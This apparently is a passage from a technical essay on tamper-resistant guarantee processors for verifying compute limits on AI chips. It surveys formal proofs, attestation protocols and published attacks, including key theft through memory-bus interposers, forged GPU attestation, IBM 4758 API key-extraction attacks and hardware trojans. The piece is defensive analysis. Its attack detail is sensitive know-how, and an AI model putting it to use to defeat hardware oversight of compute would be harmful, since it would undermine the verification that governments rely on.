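The Secure Ibex proof covers only a single fault. Two faults can defeat the design, for example by causing the same error in both cores or by causing an error in one core and suppressing the alarm. OpenTitan's designers aimed only to resist a single fault, but Hextree's double fault suggests that this standard is too low for a device whose owner may be a state.

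Proofs for larger *k* are possible. Tollec and colleagues took less than four hours to prove that a protected AES circuit resists two faults, compared with 130 hours for an earlier tool. With three faults, an attacker could corrupt the main calculation, the redundant one and the checker together. The proof for *k* = 3 succeeded only when they assumed that 22 locations in the checker were safe from faults.

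A voltage glitch may also affect much of a chip at once. Tollec and colleagues suggest in the µARCHIFI paper that one or two bit flips are a reasonable model for a laser attack, but that modelling voltage and clock glitches may require many. A single glitch could then exceed a limit of two or three faults. Most of these tools also ignore disturbances shorter than a clock cycle and the physical positions of the gates, so they cannot determine which gates a pulse would affect together.

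Some attacks reveal a secret without causing a wrong output. If a fault forces a secret bit to zero and the output doesn't change, the attacker learns that the bit was probably zero already. Nasahl and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope because their method checks only for changes in a circuit's outputs. IOActive's inspection needs no fault, so no value of *k* covers it.

An owner with an ion beam could also cut the wire that carries the alarm. A fault model can include this as a permanent fault, but when *k* = 1 the proof covers only that fault, and the next one could go undetected. The owner could then keep altering wires until the circuit no longer resembled the design in the proof. Redundancy cannot stop this indefinitely, so the guarantee processor would need an enclosure that keeps such tools away from the chip or erases its keys before the tools reach it.

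## Attestation: verified cryptography and stolen keys

Attestation lets a device sign a statement about its identity, software or behaviour that somebody far away can check. Engineers have verified parts of the process, including the cryptographic code, the measurement of firmware at start-up and the exchange of messages. All of this work assumes that the device's signing key stays secret. That secrecy matters because a government that wants to check a rival's chips may see only their messages. In 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from current server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

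### How a claim reaches a distant verifier

Suppose a government wants to know whether a chip in another country has stayed under a compute limit. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. In the factory, the device generates a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a matching public key.
2. The manufacturer signs a certificate that links the public key to that device.
3. Whenever the device starts, its permanent code computes a hash of the firmware, called a measurement.
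4. The government sends the device a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The device signs a message that contains the nonce, the measurement and a statement such as "10²⁰ operations since Monday".

The government then checks both signatures, compares the measurement with the hash of the published firmware, and looks for its own nonce. Without the nonce, the owner could save a truthful answer from a week of light chip use and resend it after a week of heavy use.

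The device's signature shows that somebody with the private key produced the message. The certificate links that key to a device, and the measurement links the device to a version of the firmware. Only a review of the firmware, or a proof about it, gives the government a reason to believe the statement itself. If anyone else has the private key, the message may not have come from the device, even though every check passes.

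Secure boot doesn't have this weakness. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) attributes the difference to secure boot needing only the manufacturer's public key, which the device must protect from being overwritten but doesn't have to keep secret. An owner who could read everything stored on the chip could forge any attestation but still couldn't sign new firmware.

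### Cryptographic code

Many signature schemes do arithmetic on large numbers, for example modulo the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. A 64-bit processor cannot hold such a number in one register, so a program may split it into five parts of 51 bits and carry any excess from one part to the next. A missing carry might affect only one multiplication out of billions of billions, but an attacker might be able to construct that case.

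Fiat-Crypto generates this arithmetic along with a machine-checked proof that the code gives the right answer for every input. Google uses some of its code in Chrome. HACL\*, which Firefox uses in part, covers whole algorithms for encryption, hashing and signing. Its developers have proved that the code stays within its memory buffers, computes the function in the standard, and never lets a secret determine which branch it takes or which address it reads. The last property prevents most timing leaks if, as assumed earlier, multiplication always takes the same time.

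Verification of post-quantum cryptography is more recent. Libcrux, a Rust library, includes verified code for ML-KEM, a post-quantum method of exchanging keys, but a guarantee processor also needs post-quantum signatures. For these, the security proof needs checking as well as the code. In *Fixing and Mechanizing the Security Proof of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts and Dilithium* (2023), Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues tried to formalise the published security proof for Dilithium, which became the ML-DSA signature standard, and found a gap in the proof. They repaired it and checked one version of the repaired proof by computer. The scheme's claimed security level survived, but people had accepted the faulty proof for years.

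### Measuring the firmware

An industry standard called DICE makes the signing key depend on the firmware. The device has a permanent secret *U*. At start-up, its permanent code computes the firmware's hash *H*(*F*) and combines it with *U* using a one-way function to get a new secret, *s* = *f*(*U*, *H*(*F*)). It passes *s* to the firmware and blocks access to *U* until the next restart. The firmware derives its signing key from *s*. If the owner changes a single bit of the firmware, the altered version gets an unrelated key and cannot sign as the approved one.

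In 2021, researchers at the University of California, Davis, and Microsoft published DICE\*, an implementation proven to perform these steps as specified, use memory safely and not leak secrets through timing. It uses HACL\* for cryptography.

The proof assumes that the processor runs the firmware it hashed. Courdesses used a laser to break this assumption on the RP2350. A measurement also describes the firmware only at start-up. If an owner later exploits a bug in a running rule program, the device will keep reporting the approved hash even though the program no longer behaves as written. The government therefore still needs the kernel and firmware proofs described earlier.

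### The message exchange

Hardware companies have a common standard for this exchange, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). Its backers include AMD, Google, Intel and Nvidia, and the group that maintains PCIe has adopted it. Cremers, Dax and Naska built the first formal models of the protocol in *Formal Analysis of SPDM*. They used Tamarin, a tool that treats encryption and signatures as perfect. In their models, the attacker can read, change, delete or insert any message on the network, but cannot sign or decrypt anything without the right key.

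The property most relevant to a guarantee processor is this:

*If a verifier accepts measurement m under a public key that honest device D generated, then D sent m earlier.*

Tamarin took six seconds to prove that SPDM delivers measurements unaltered. Building the models took about six to seven person-months, because the researchers had to work out what the protocol does from almost 200 pages of English. The proof doesn't guarantee that a measurement means anything useful, because SPDM lets the manufacturer choose what it contains, such as a hash of the firmware or a version number.

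Cremers and colleagues also found several weaknesses in the design:

- In one mode, the device may leave out its own nonce. Protection against old messages then depends on a session number to which each side contributes only two bytes. If the device chose its two bytes at random, a replayed message would match once in 65,536 attempts on average, or in under two hours at ten attempts a second.
- The standard allows counters in place of some random nonces and says they must never repeat, but it also allows resets, which usually erase a device's working memory. The owner of a guarantee processor could reset it at will.
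- Manufacturers may add their own commands with very few restrictions. If a command reuses the protocol's secret keys, it can break the guarantees of the whole design.
- The protocol authenticates keys and not devices. If three devices share one key, a verifier cannot tell which of them replied.

The full protocol was too complex for Tamarin, so the researchers divided it into four models. They warned that this could miss attacks that combine messages from different modes. When they later analysed the modes together, in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, Tamarin found such an attack. It let an attacker who controlled the network completely defeat authentication between devices with a shared secret key. Each of the earlier theorems was true of its own model, but real devices can switch between modes. The standard now includes the researchers' fix.

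*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) describes a flaw in AMD's system for protecting virtual machines. A cloud provider could convince a third party that a protected program was running on a machine with secure, up-to-date firmware when it wasn't. The flaw would matter even more if the chip owner were a rival government, which could use this attack to hide that it was running old firmware with a known bug. The paper proposes small changes that would let the third party detect when a program moves to a vulnerable machine.

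*TNIC* (2025) is closer to the interlock, since it describes a trusted network card. Its designers used Tamarin to prove properties of the card's attestation protocol, which shows that current tools could verify this part of a flexHEG device. But their theorems apply only to an "uncompromised" card, and the owner of a flexHEG device may have spent months trying to compromise it.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

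Guarantee processors also have to authenticate each other. Petrie and Aarne outline a seven-step protocol that lets the devices in a cluster exchange encrypted data:

1. The devices receive a list of which device may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor finds its own receivers in the list.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside governance system that approves the connections or from a table stored on the device.
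4. It generates a random session key, with which it will encrypt everything it sends.
5. It encrypts the session key with each receiver's public key and sends it to them.
6. The receivers decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

If step 3 uses the governance system, that system would see the cluster's configuration before any work starts, and could also limit bandwidth or duration. Using the table instead would reveal nothing about the cluster, but the owner could impersonate a receiver by getting a false key into the table. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party that monitors the factory publish its own table, so that outsiders can check for differences.

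The steps as listed have a gap that Tamarin would probably find quickly. Anyone who knows device B's public key can encrypt a session key for B and claim to be device A. An approval certificate shows that A may send data to B, but an attacker can copy the certificate. Petrie and Aarne require authenticated communication elsewhere in their design, so a complete version would presumably have A sign the session key, the receivers' names and something to prevent replay.

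Even with that signature, all of A's receivers know the same key. Sharing a key is efficient because AI training often sends the same data to many devices, and A has to encrypt it only once. If 10,000 devices all send data to each other, they need 10,000 session keys. With a separate key for each sender-receiver pair, they would need almost 100 million.

But suppose the owner has broken into device C, which is one of A's receivers. C can now encrypt a message with A's session key and send it to B. The property that fails is the basic one:

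*If B accepts message m as coming from A, then A sent m.*

The shared key supports only a weaker property, that A *or one of its receivers* sent *m*. With 10,000 devices, B has to trust all of them. If each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being compromised, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was.

C could already misreport its own work, so forging A's messages is useful mainly for using A's privileges. If A is the only device that loads audited training data, C could pass off unaudited data as A's. Inspectors who traced the data would then examine the wrong device. C could also read anything that A had encrypted for B alone.

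### Occasional signatures

Petrie and Aarne suggest limiting forgery by having the sender occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of the hashes of everything it has sent. A could keep a running hash, computing each new one from the latest message and the previous hash, and sign it at regular checkpoints. B would compute the same hash from the messages it accepted. If one of them was forged, B's hash would not match A's, and C could not sign a false one because it doesn't have A's private key.

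This restores the missing property, but only after a delay. The verified signing device described earlier needs tens of millions of clock cycles per signature, so at one gigahertz it could sign at most about 100 times a second. If A signed ten times a second and sent 100 gigabytes a second, B might accept up to 10 gigabytes of forged data before the next checkpoint. B would have to save a snapshot at each checkpoint so it could undo any work based on forged data. It also shouldn't sign a certificate for the finished model until the last checkpoint has passed.

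The owner controls the network and could block A's signatures, so B has to treat a missing signature as a failure. Networks also lose packets, and a single lost packet would make B's running value wrong even if nobody had cheated. Petrie and Aarne note that dropped packets need careful handling. Instead of relying on a running value, A could number its messages and send a signed list of their hashes, which B would compare with the messages it received. With 32-byte hashes and 1,000-byte messages, this would add about 3% to the traffic.

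The remedy seems worth having because it would limit how long a compromised receiver could pose as the sender. It would not stop that receiver from reading data, so A should use a separate key for data that only B may see. The remedy also depends entirely on A's private key staying secret.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Confidential computing runs programs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this separates the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. A TEE can also attest that it ran the customer's code. Petrie and Aarne consider TEEs a fast route to credible records of AI training, and mention that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on such records. In EQTY's approach, hardware keys in the processor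 and the GPU sign a record of the software the machine loads.

Three research projects defeated these protections in 2025. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. Server processors encrypt the data they keep in that memory, but their method always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Someone watching the traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out what they are.

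| Attack | What the interposer does | What the researchers obtained | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Redirects access to memory | The ability to read and change memory protected by Intel's SGX | Less than €50 |
| WireTap | Observes older (DDR4) memory | An SGX attestation key | Less than $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Observes current (DDR5) memory | Attestation keys for SGX and for Intel's newer TDX, and signing keys from a program protected by AMD's SEV-SNP | Less than $1,000 |

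The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. The figure for WireTap comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

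The AMD result is also a warning about proofs of cryptographic code. The running time of OpenSSL's signing program did not depend on the key, but the ciphertext in memory depended on it enough to reveal it. HACL\*'s proof concerns branches and memory addresses, so it would not rule out this kind of leak either.

Chuang and colleagues used their stolen Intel key to defeat GPU attestation without breaking into a GPU. They forged the processor's attestation and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them pass Nvidia's checks while running AI software without any protection. Intel says its service for checking both chips together collects independent evidence from the processor and the GPU, and that the driver on the server supplies the GPU's evidence. If nothing reliably ties the two pieces of evidence to the same machine, both signatures can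 be valid even though the combined claim is false. A guarantee processor should therefore put its own identity and the accelerator's in one signed statement. Cremers and colleagues similarly recommend including device identifiers in the record of each SPDM exchange.

The manufacturers did not treat the attacks as flaws they had to fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel states that the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors.

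This position is defensible for ordinary cloud computing, where customers rely on the data centre to keep intruders away from the machines. Some proposed remedies make that reliance explicit. *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that combines the chip manufacturer's attestation with one from the data centre's operator, and mentions a planned Intel feature, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that also addresses physical attacks. The operator's attestation does not help if the operator is the suspected attacker. Another remedy is to accept only specific processors known to be in secure places, but for a rival's data centre this would require inspectors.

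A guarantee processor could avoid these attacks by keeping its keys in memory on its own chip, where no interposer can reach the traffic. It would still need external memory for its logs. Intel's earlier processors for personal computers had stronger memory encryption, but its server processors use a weaker method to protect up to a terabyte instead of 512 megabytes. A guarantee processor might need little enough memory to use the stronger method. An attacker would then have to get inside the chip itself, which is much harder than adding a board to a memory socket.

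### What remains true after a theft

The SPDM theorem assumes that an honest device generated the key and that nobody else knows it. Once an owner has copied the key, that assumption is false. The theorem is still true, but it does not cover this case, so the government can no longer use it to conclude that the device sent the message. The government also cannot tell that the key was copied. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the private key can produce all the right replies without running the protocol on the device. The TEE.fail researchers forged a statement with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest level of trust, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post.

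Giving each device its own key limits the damage in some cases. Keysight (2025) notes that one leaked SGX key compromises only one processor's identity. But a verifier cannot tell that a thief is using it, so Keysight still describes the result as "Break Once, Run Everywhere". How much a stolen key is worth depends on what the verifier asks:

- If it accepts a statement from any genuine device, one stolen key is enough to forge as many statements as the thief likes.
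- If it has a register of devices and requires a separate statement from each, the owner needs the key of every device whose use it wants to hide.
- If one device signs a certificate for a whole training run, one stolen key can hide the work of thousands of chips.

The certificate for a limit on training compute is of the last kind, so it needs more than one signature. In many training runs, a large number of devices end up with the same model and log of operations. The verifier could choose three of these devices at random after the run and ask each to sign the total and a hash of the model. If the owner had stolen the keys of 1% of the devices, the chance that all three chosen devices had stolen keys would be one in a million.

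Revoking a stolen key means that verifiers stop accepting it, but somebody first has to discover the theft. One way to do this is to number every statement a device signs. If two different statements have the same number, somebody has probably copied the key. This works against an outside thief, because the real device keeps signing too. It is much weaker against the owner, who can switch the real device off and let the copy continue from the next number.

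A thief can also backdate new statements, so after a theft the verifier cannot rely on the date inside a message. If the verifier knew when the theft happened, it could still trust statements whose hashes had appeared in a public record before then. Other guarantee processors also need to receive the revocation. An owner could block that message, so certificates should expire, like the licences described earlier.

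DICE can help if the owner obtained the key through a bug in the firmware. The repaired firmware has a different hash and therefore a different signing key, and verifiers can refuse the old one. But an owner who extracts the permanent secret *U* can calculate the key for every version, including future ones. If the same method worked on every chip of that design, the parties would have to revoke all of them, including those of honest owners, or keep accepting statements that might be forged.

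Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that the parties can investigate any accelerator that stops sending it. But an owner with a copy of the device's key could keep sending the signal from another computer while technicians took the real device apart. The signal is therefore useful only if opening the enclosure destroys the key before anyone can copy it.

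## The IBM 4758: a formally modelled processor in a tamper-responding case

In August 1997, IBM began selling the 4758, a plug-in card that erased its keys when somebody tampered with it. It had a 486 processor, an ordinary PC chip of the time, and banks used the card to protect cash machine PINs. It is the closest historical precedent for a guarantee processor. Other companies could write programs for it, and its designers expected attacks by people with physical access to it.

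In November 1998 the IBM 4758 became the first device to reach Level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-1, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. At Level 4, an independent laboratory tries whatever physical attacks it can, and the manufacturer must supply a formal model of the software and a proof that it is secure within that model. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999) reports that the documentation came to almost 1,000 pages, and that the formal part alone was longer and more complex than two doctoral theses.

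### Layers with different owners

The card's code had four layers. Layers 0 and 1 were Miniboot, a start-up program that checked and installed updates. Layer 2 was the operating system and layer 3 the application. Each layer could have a different owner, who signed its updates remotely. The designers assumed that the owners might distrust each other and that there might be nobody trustworthy near the card.

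*Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (2001) describes how the card protected its lower layers with a hardware ratchet, a setting that could increase but not decrease until the card restarted. Miniboot raised the ratchet before starting the operating system, and a small separate processor then blocked all access to Miniboot's secrets and all changes to its code. If an attacker took over the operating system, the next restart would still run an intact Miniboot, which could install a repaired operating system. A guarantee processor could protect its update code and signing key from faulty rule programs in the same way, without relying on a kernel.

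### Erasing the keys

The card kept its most important secrets in 8.5 kilobytes of battery-powered memory. If a sensor detected tampering, a circuit cut the memory's power and shorted its supply connection to ground, which erased its contents almost at once. The designers used only hardware for this because they considered software too slow and unreliable. The card also had a larger flash memory that it could not erase quickly, so it encrypted any secrets there with a key stored in the small memory.

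The University of Cambridge website *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes the card's physical defences. Four overlapping zigzag conductors ran through a plastic sheet around the electronics. The sheet sat in a chemically similar resin, so anyone who tried to remove the resin would probably break a conductor and trigger erasure of the keys. Memory chilled below about −20°C can keep its contents for minutes without power, and X-rays cause a similar problem, so the card had temperature and radiation sensors and erased its keys if it got too cold.

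The standard required the card to detect any penetration, but no laboratory could test for every possible hole. Smith and colleagues therefore negotiated a specification with the laboratory and NIST, the US standards agency. It was based on the best drilling techniques of the time, so Level 4 meant resistance to the tools and attacks of the 1990s.

### What IBM proved

Smith and Austel (1998), in *Trusting Trusted Hardware*, set out the goals in formal terms. One of them, slightly simplified, was this:

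*If the code in a layer changes while the card is untampered, and the change is not just a failure, then somebody with a secret key belonging to the owner of that layer or a lower one ordered it.*

Other goals covered access to secrets, proof of which software was running, and recovery from faults. The team wrote the model and its proofs in ACL2, a theorem prover. The model had to include power cuts, memory failures and tamper alarms as steps, because any of these could interrupt an update. The standard allowed a hand proof, but Smith and colleagues wanted a machine to check it, because the handwritten design already looked correct to people. The proof succeeded, and mainly showed that many of the software's tests were redundant.

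The proof had three important limits. It assumed that the tamper response worked, which was left to laboratory testing. It applied to a model that engineers had matched to the source code with annotated flowcharts, whereas seL4's proof covers the code itself. It also covered only Miniboot. IBM (1998) defined the validated module as the hardware and Miniboot. NIST's *Certificate #121*, for a version that included the operating system, gives an overall rating of only Level 3.

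In its later security policy for a successor to the card, IBM claims only that if a message carries the valid signature of a particular application on an untampered card, either that application produced the message or the application gave away its key.

### Keys that came out through permitted commands

Most banks used IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA) application. It stored a bank's keys outside the card, encrypted under a master key that never left the card. To send a key to another bank, the card encrypted it under an exporter key that both banks shared. An attacker who knew an exporter key could therefore export the key for customers' PINs through the card and then decrypt it.

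Bond, in *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets*, described weaknesses in the CCA's commands. Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, turned them into a working attack that exploited three features:

- Bank officers entered an important key in several parts, which the card combined with XOR, an operation that flips chosen bits. One officer could use this command to create 16,384 keys that differed from each other in known ways. Finding any one of them would reveal the rest.
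- Each of these was a DES key of 56 bits. Clayton and Bond's $995 circuit board tested 33 million keys a second and would have needed 69 years to try them all. But it could look for all 16,384 at once, which cut the average wait to 2⁵⁶ / (33.33 × 10⁶ × 16,384) seconds, or about 37 hours.
- The CCA refused to export a strong key under a weak one. Its strong keys had two halves, *A* and *B*, and the card encrypted with *A*, decrypted with *B* and encrypted with *A* again. If *A* and *B* were equal, two of these steps cancelled out and left ordinary DES. The CCA let users swap halves between keys, so the weak keys (*A*, *A*) and (*B*, *B*) could produce (*A*, *B*). The card accepted this as a strong key, even though the attacker could find both halves.

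The attack required about ten minutes of access to the card, plus two searches that took between 5 and 37 hours each in practice. One dishonest insider with permission to combine key parts could carry it out. Nobody opened the case, so the sensors had nothing to detect. According to the website, no physical attack on the card was known as of November 2001.

The modelled part, Miniboot, didn't fail either. Researchers at the University of Cambridge attribute the attack purely to faults in the specification, so a proof that the CCA's code matched its specification would have succeeded. The missing theorem was that no sequence of permitted commands reveals a protected key. *IBM CCA API* lists versions of the original and repaired command sets that researchers later wrote for Maude-NPA, a protocol analysis tool. Like Tamarin, such tools usually treat encryption as unbreakable, so they might find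 the XOR trick but miss the cheap search for DES keys.

### Repairs and new commands

In February 2002 IBM released version 2.41 of the CCA. It separated changing a key from checking it, so that no single person could do both. It also stopped weak keys from turning into strong ones during import, and refused to export strong keys under weak ones. However, IBM let customers switch these fixes off so that they could install the new version for other reasons without changing how they worked.

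Clayton and Bond found the problem with key halves in a second command only because they carried out the attack instead of just describing it. They concluded that patching commands one at a time was unlikely to solve every problem. Three years later, *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA* (Adida, Bond and colleagues, 2005) supported this conclusion with two commands that IBM had added for sending keys and PINs to smart cards. The user supplied a message, and the 4758 inserted a secret key at a position the user chose and encrypted the result in blocks of eight bytes.

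Suppose the user supplies zeros and asks the card to insert the key after the seventh byte. The first block then contains seven zeros and the first byte of the key. That byte has only 256 possible values, so the user can have the card encrypt all 256 possible blocks and see which one matches. The user then moves the key one place to the left to find its second byte, and repeats this for the remaining bytes. A 16-byte key takes about 4,096 trial encryptions, whereas trying every possible key would be infeasible. Adida and colleagues worked from IBM's documentation and did not test the attack on a card. It works only if the card accepts any starting position for the key.

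A guarantee processor whose rules change over the years could fail in the same way. Suppose it has a command that checks the operation count and signs a statement that the chip is under its limit. Later, the governments approve a command that signs any text a developer supplies, so that developers can label their models. An owner could then submit the text of a false compute certificate and receive a genuine signature, even though each command matched its own specification. Requiring several governments to sign the update would not help, because they would all have approved it. The device could prevent this particular attack by adding a tag, which the user cannot choose, to everything it signs. But the general theorem is about combinations of commands, so engineers would have to prove it again for every update that added a command.

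IBM could at least replace the CCA on cards already in use, which was the purpose of the modelled layers. This makes a proof of the update mechanism valuable, even if it doesn't cover the rules the mechanism installs.

### Putting an accelerator inside

IBM based its later 4764 and 4765 cards on the 4758. Petrie and Aarne count four devices on sale with Level 4 certification, from IBM and Private Machines. The largest may be Private Machines' ENFORCER SRX1, which HashiCorp's *Private Machines* page describes as a complete server certified at Level 4. There appears to be no public report of an enclosure built or tested for an AI accelerator in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed a tamper-resistant GPU module as a suggested project. Leading firms estimated that developing tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to 4 years.

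Heat is the most obvious problem. The 4758's case made it hard to cool and limited the speed of the components inside, though an ordinary card of its type could draw at most 25 watts. An Nvidia B200 accelerator produces up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to get this heat out:

- A very thin barrier that conducts heat well could fit between the chip and its cooler.
- Air could pass through a metal-coated foam with no straight path for a probe.
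- Liquid could circulate in a sealed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

Cables are another difficulty. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that fast links between chips have to cross the enclosure wall, as cooling does. The 4758 needed only one connection, to its host computer. An enclosure around a whole rack would keep the NVLink connections inside. It would also be easier to deploy because it wouldn't have to fit each type of chip closely.

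But a larger enclosure needs more repairs. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, a rack of 72 accelerators would be interrupted every 26 days. Even if only one interruption in ten required a repair inside the enclosure, a technician would have to open it every eight or nine months. The owner could seal in spare accelerators instead. At one failure every eight or nine months, about seven of the 72 would fail in five years. Petrie and Aarne think spares are easier to use in Nvidia's NVL72 racks than in Google's grid of chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between others. An attacker who opened a rack-sized enclosure would also get 72 accelerators at once.

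### Detecting a breach

A conductive mesh like the 4758's is the best-established sensor. The device measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if somebody cuts the mesh. Another method sends radio waves through the inside of the enclosure and detects changes in their reflections. This could suit an enclosure with openings for air, but the tests of the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite used only metal probes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that nobody has extensively tested anti-tamper techniques on high-performance AI chips.

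A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences, such as variations in the electrical properties of a mesh. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the device can no longer reconstruct the key. A PUF needs no battery, but generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The key must also pass through ordinary wires and registers whenever the device uses it, and an attacker might read it there.

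All these sensors have to tolerate some noise without missing a small hole. Suppose an enclosure checks its sensors 1,000 times a second, or about 30 billion times a year. To average no more than one false alarm in 1,000 years, it can raise a false alarm on at most about one check in 30 trillion. An owner of 100,000 such enclosures would still have about 100 false alarms a year.

### Disabling the chip

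False alarms would do more harm than they did for the 4758. A stolen 4758 was of little use without its keys, but an accelerator without keys can still train a model if the owner bypasses the guarantee processor. One proposal is to encrypt the accelerator's firmware with the PUF key, so that a breach makes the firmware unusable. But Petrie and Aarne point out that a single leaked copy of the decrypted firmware might unlock every chip of that type.

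To stop an overt adversary, the enclosure therefore has to disable the accelerator permanently. One way is to use antifuses, tiny connections that start open and close permanently when a high voltage is applied. Designers could spread thousands or millions of them through the chip and make the chip work only with a particular pattern of open and closed antifuses. An alarm would then close many of them at once, breaking the pattern. Manufacturers would have to design antifuses into the chip, but large capacitors that burn out critical parts with a voltage surge could be added to existing accelerators.

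Engineers could prove that the control circuit starts this process within a fixed time of an alarm. They could also require stronger evidence for permanent disablement than for erasing keys, because inspectors could remedy a mistaken erasure. But an overt adversary would try to finish the attack after the keys are erased and before the evidence is strong enough to trigger disablement. A proof about the circuit also cannot establish that the sensors will detect the attack.

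Petrie and Aarne judge from public research that the best enclosures are very hard to defeat, though probably not beyond nation-states. They find it difficult to estimate how much it would cost to break each additional device. A Level 4 certificate does not provide that figure, since it records only that one laboratory's attacks failed. *AI Security Priorities* also notes that the current standard, FIPS 140-3, was not explicitly designed with states in mind.

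## Checking that the manufactured chip is the verified design

An enclosure can keep tools away from a finished chip, but it doesn't protect against changes made at the factory. The proofs about processor cores apply to RTL, and a factory could make a chip that differs from it. For example, it could insert a hardware trojan, which is a deliberate change to a circuit that weakens it or gives somebody hidden control. Formal tools can check the steps from RTL to the file that the factory receives, but checking what the factory made requires examining the chips.

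### From source code to silicon

Most companies that design chips do not own an advanced factory. They send a layout, a file of geometric shapes, to a contract manufacturer called a foundry.

| Step | What happens | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | A tool turns the RTL into a netlist of logic gates | Formal equivalence checking |
| Layout | A tool arranges standard cells (ready-made gates from a library) and draws the wires between them | Equivalence checking, then a comparison of the shapes with the netlist |
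| Masks | The foundry makes stencils that project each layer onto the silicon | Inspection of the masks against the layout |
| Fabrication | The foundry builds transistors and wires layer by layer | Electrical tests and microscopy |
| Packaging | A factory cuts out the chips and mounts them in cases | Electrical tests, X-rays and records of who held the chips |

An equivalence checker matches each register in the RTL with one in the netlist. For each pair, it searches for inputs that would give the two registers different next values. Suppose the RTL computes *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and the netlist computes (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*). These expressions agree for all four combinations of inputs. Larger circuits have too many combinations to list, so the tool uses a SAT solver. If all the registers start equal and their next values always agree, they stay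 equal, and a proof about the RTL's behaviour also holds for the netlist. The check covers only normal operation, so it would not have detected that a design tool had weakened OpenTitan's fault protection.

Another tool reconstructs the transistors and connections from the shapes in the layout and compares them with the netlist. Together, these checks show that the layout file matches the RTL, provided the tools work and the library describes its cells correctly. A rival government would probably need the foundry's permission to repeat these checks, because foundries usually keep their libraries confidential.

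Someone could still alter the file after the last check. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends protecting the file's integrity when the designer submits it, restricting access to it and logging every change. These measures help against an outsider or a single dishonest employee, but they do not prove that the foundry used the file.

Electrical tests can miss a trojan that stays inactive until triggered. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need 585 years to try them all.

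### Comparing chips with their design files

In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues tested whether microscope images could reveal deliberate changes to a chip. They could not add trojans to finished chips, so one researcher altered the design files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*). The others then looked for mismatches between the images and the files without knowing what had changed or where.

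Researchers prepared four chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre process generations, and took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers, which contain the standard cells. Software compared the images with the design files cell by cell. It found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000.

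Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed these images with a new method. The method reduces each cell to the positions of its vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and finds the cell type with the most similar pattern. The table covers the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another, six on each chip.

| Process | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by the new method | False alarms with the new method |
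|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The new method did badly on the 65 nm chip because it mistook bright flaws in the images for vias.

Analysing the 28 nm chip took about 26 hours on a laptop, including two to four hours of manual review, and much of that work is necessary only once for each cell library. The imaging is harder. It destroys the chip and, according to Dorschel and colleagues, requires expensive equipment and long hours from skilled operators. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip.

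Images of the lowest layers also leave out most of the wiring. Raspberry Pi repaired the RP2350 by changing some of its wiring layers, so images of the cells alone might not distinguish the repaired chip from the vulnerable one. Inspectors would have to remove and photograph the other layers too.

Neither team tested anything finer than 28 nm, whereas current AI accelerators use processes of about 3 to 5 nm. Dorschel and colleagues expect inspection to get harder as cells shrink. On their scale, where 1 means identical via patterns, the average similarity between cells with different functions was 0.35 to 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nm. The 28 nm figure comes from only one library, so the trend is uncertain. But it is a reason to put the small verified core on a separate chip made with an older process, if such a chip would be fast enough.

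### Opposite functions, identical appearance

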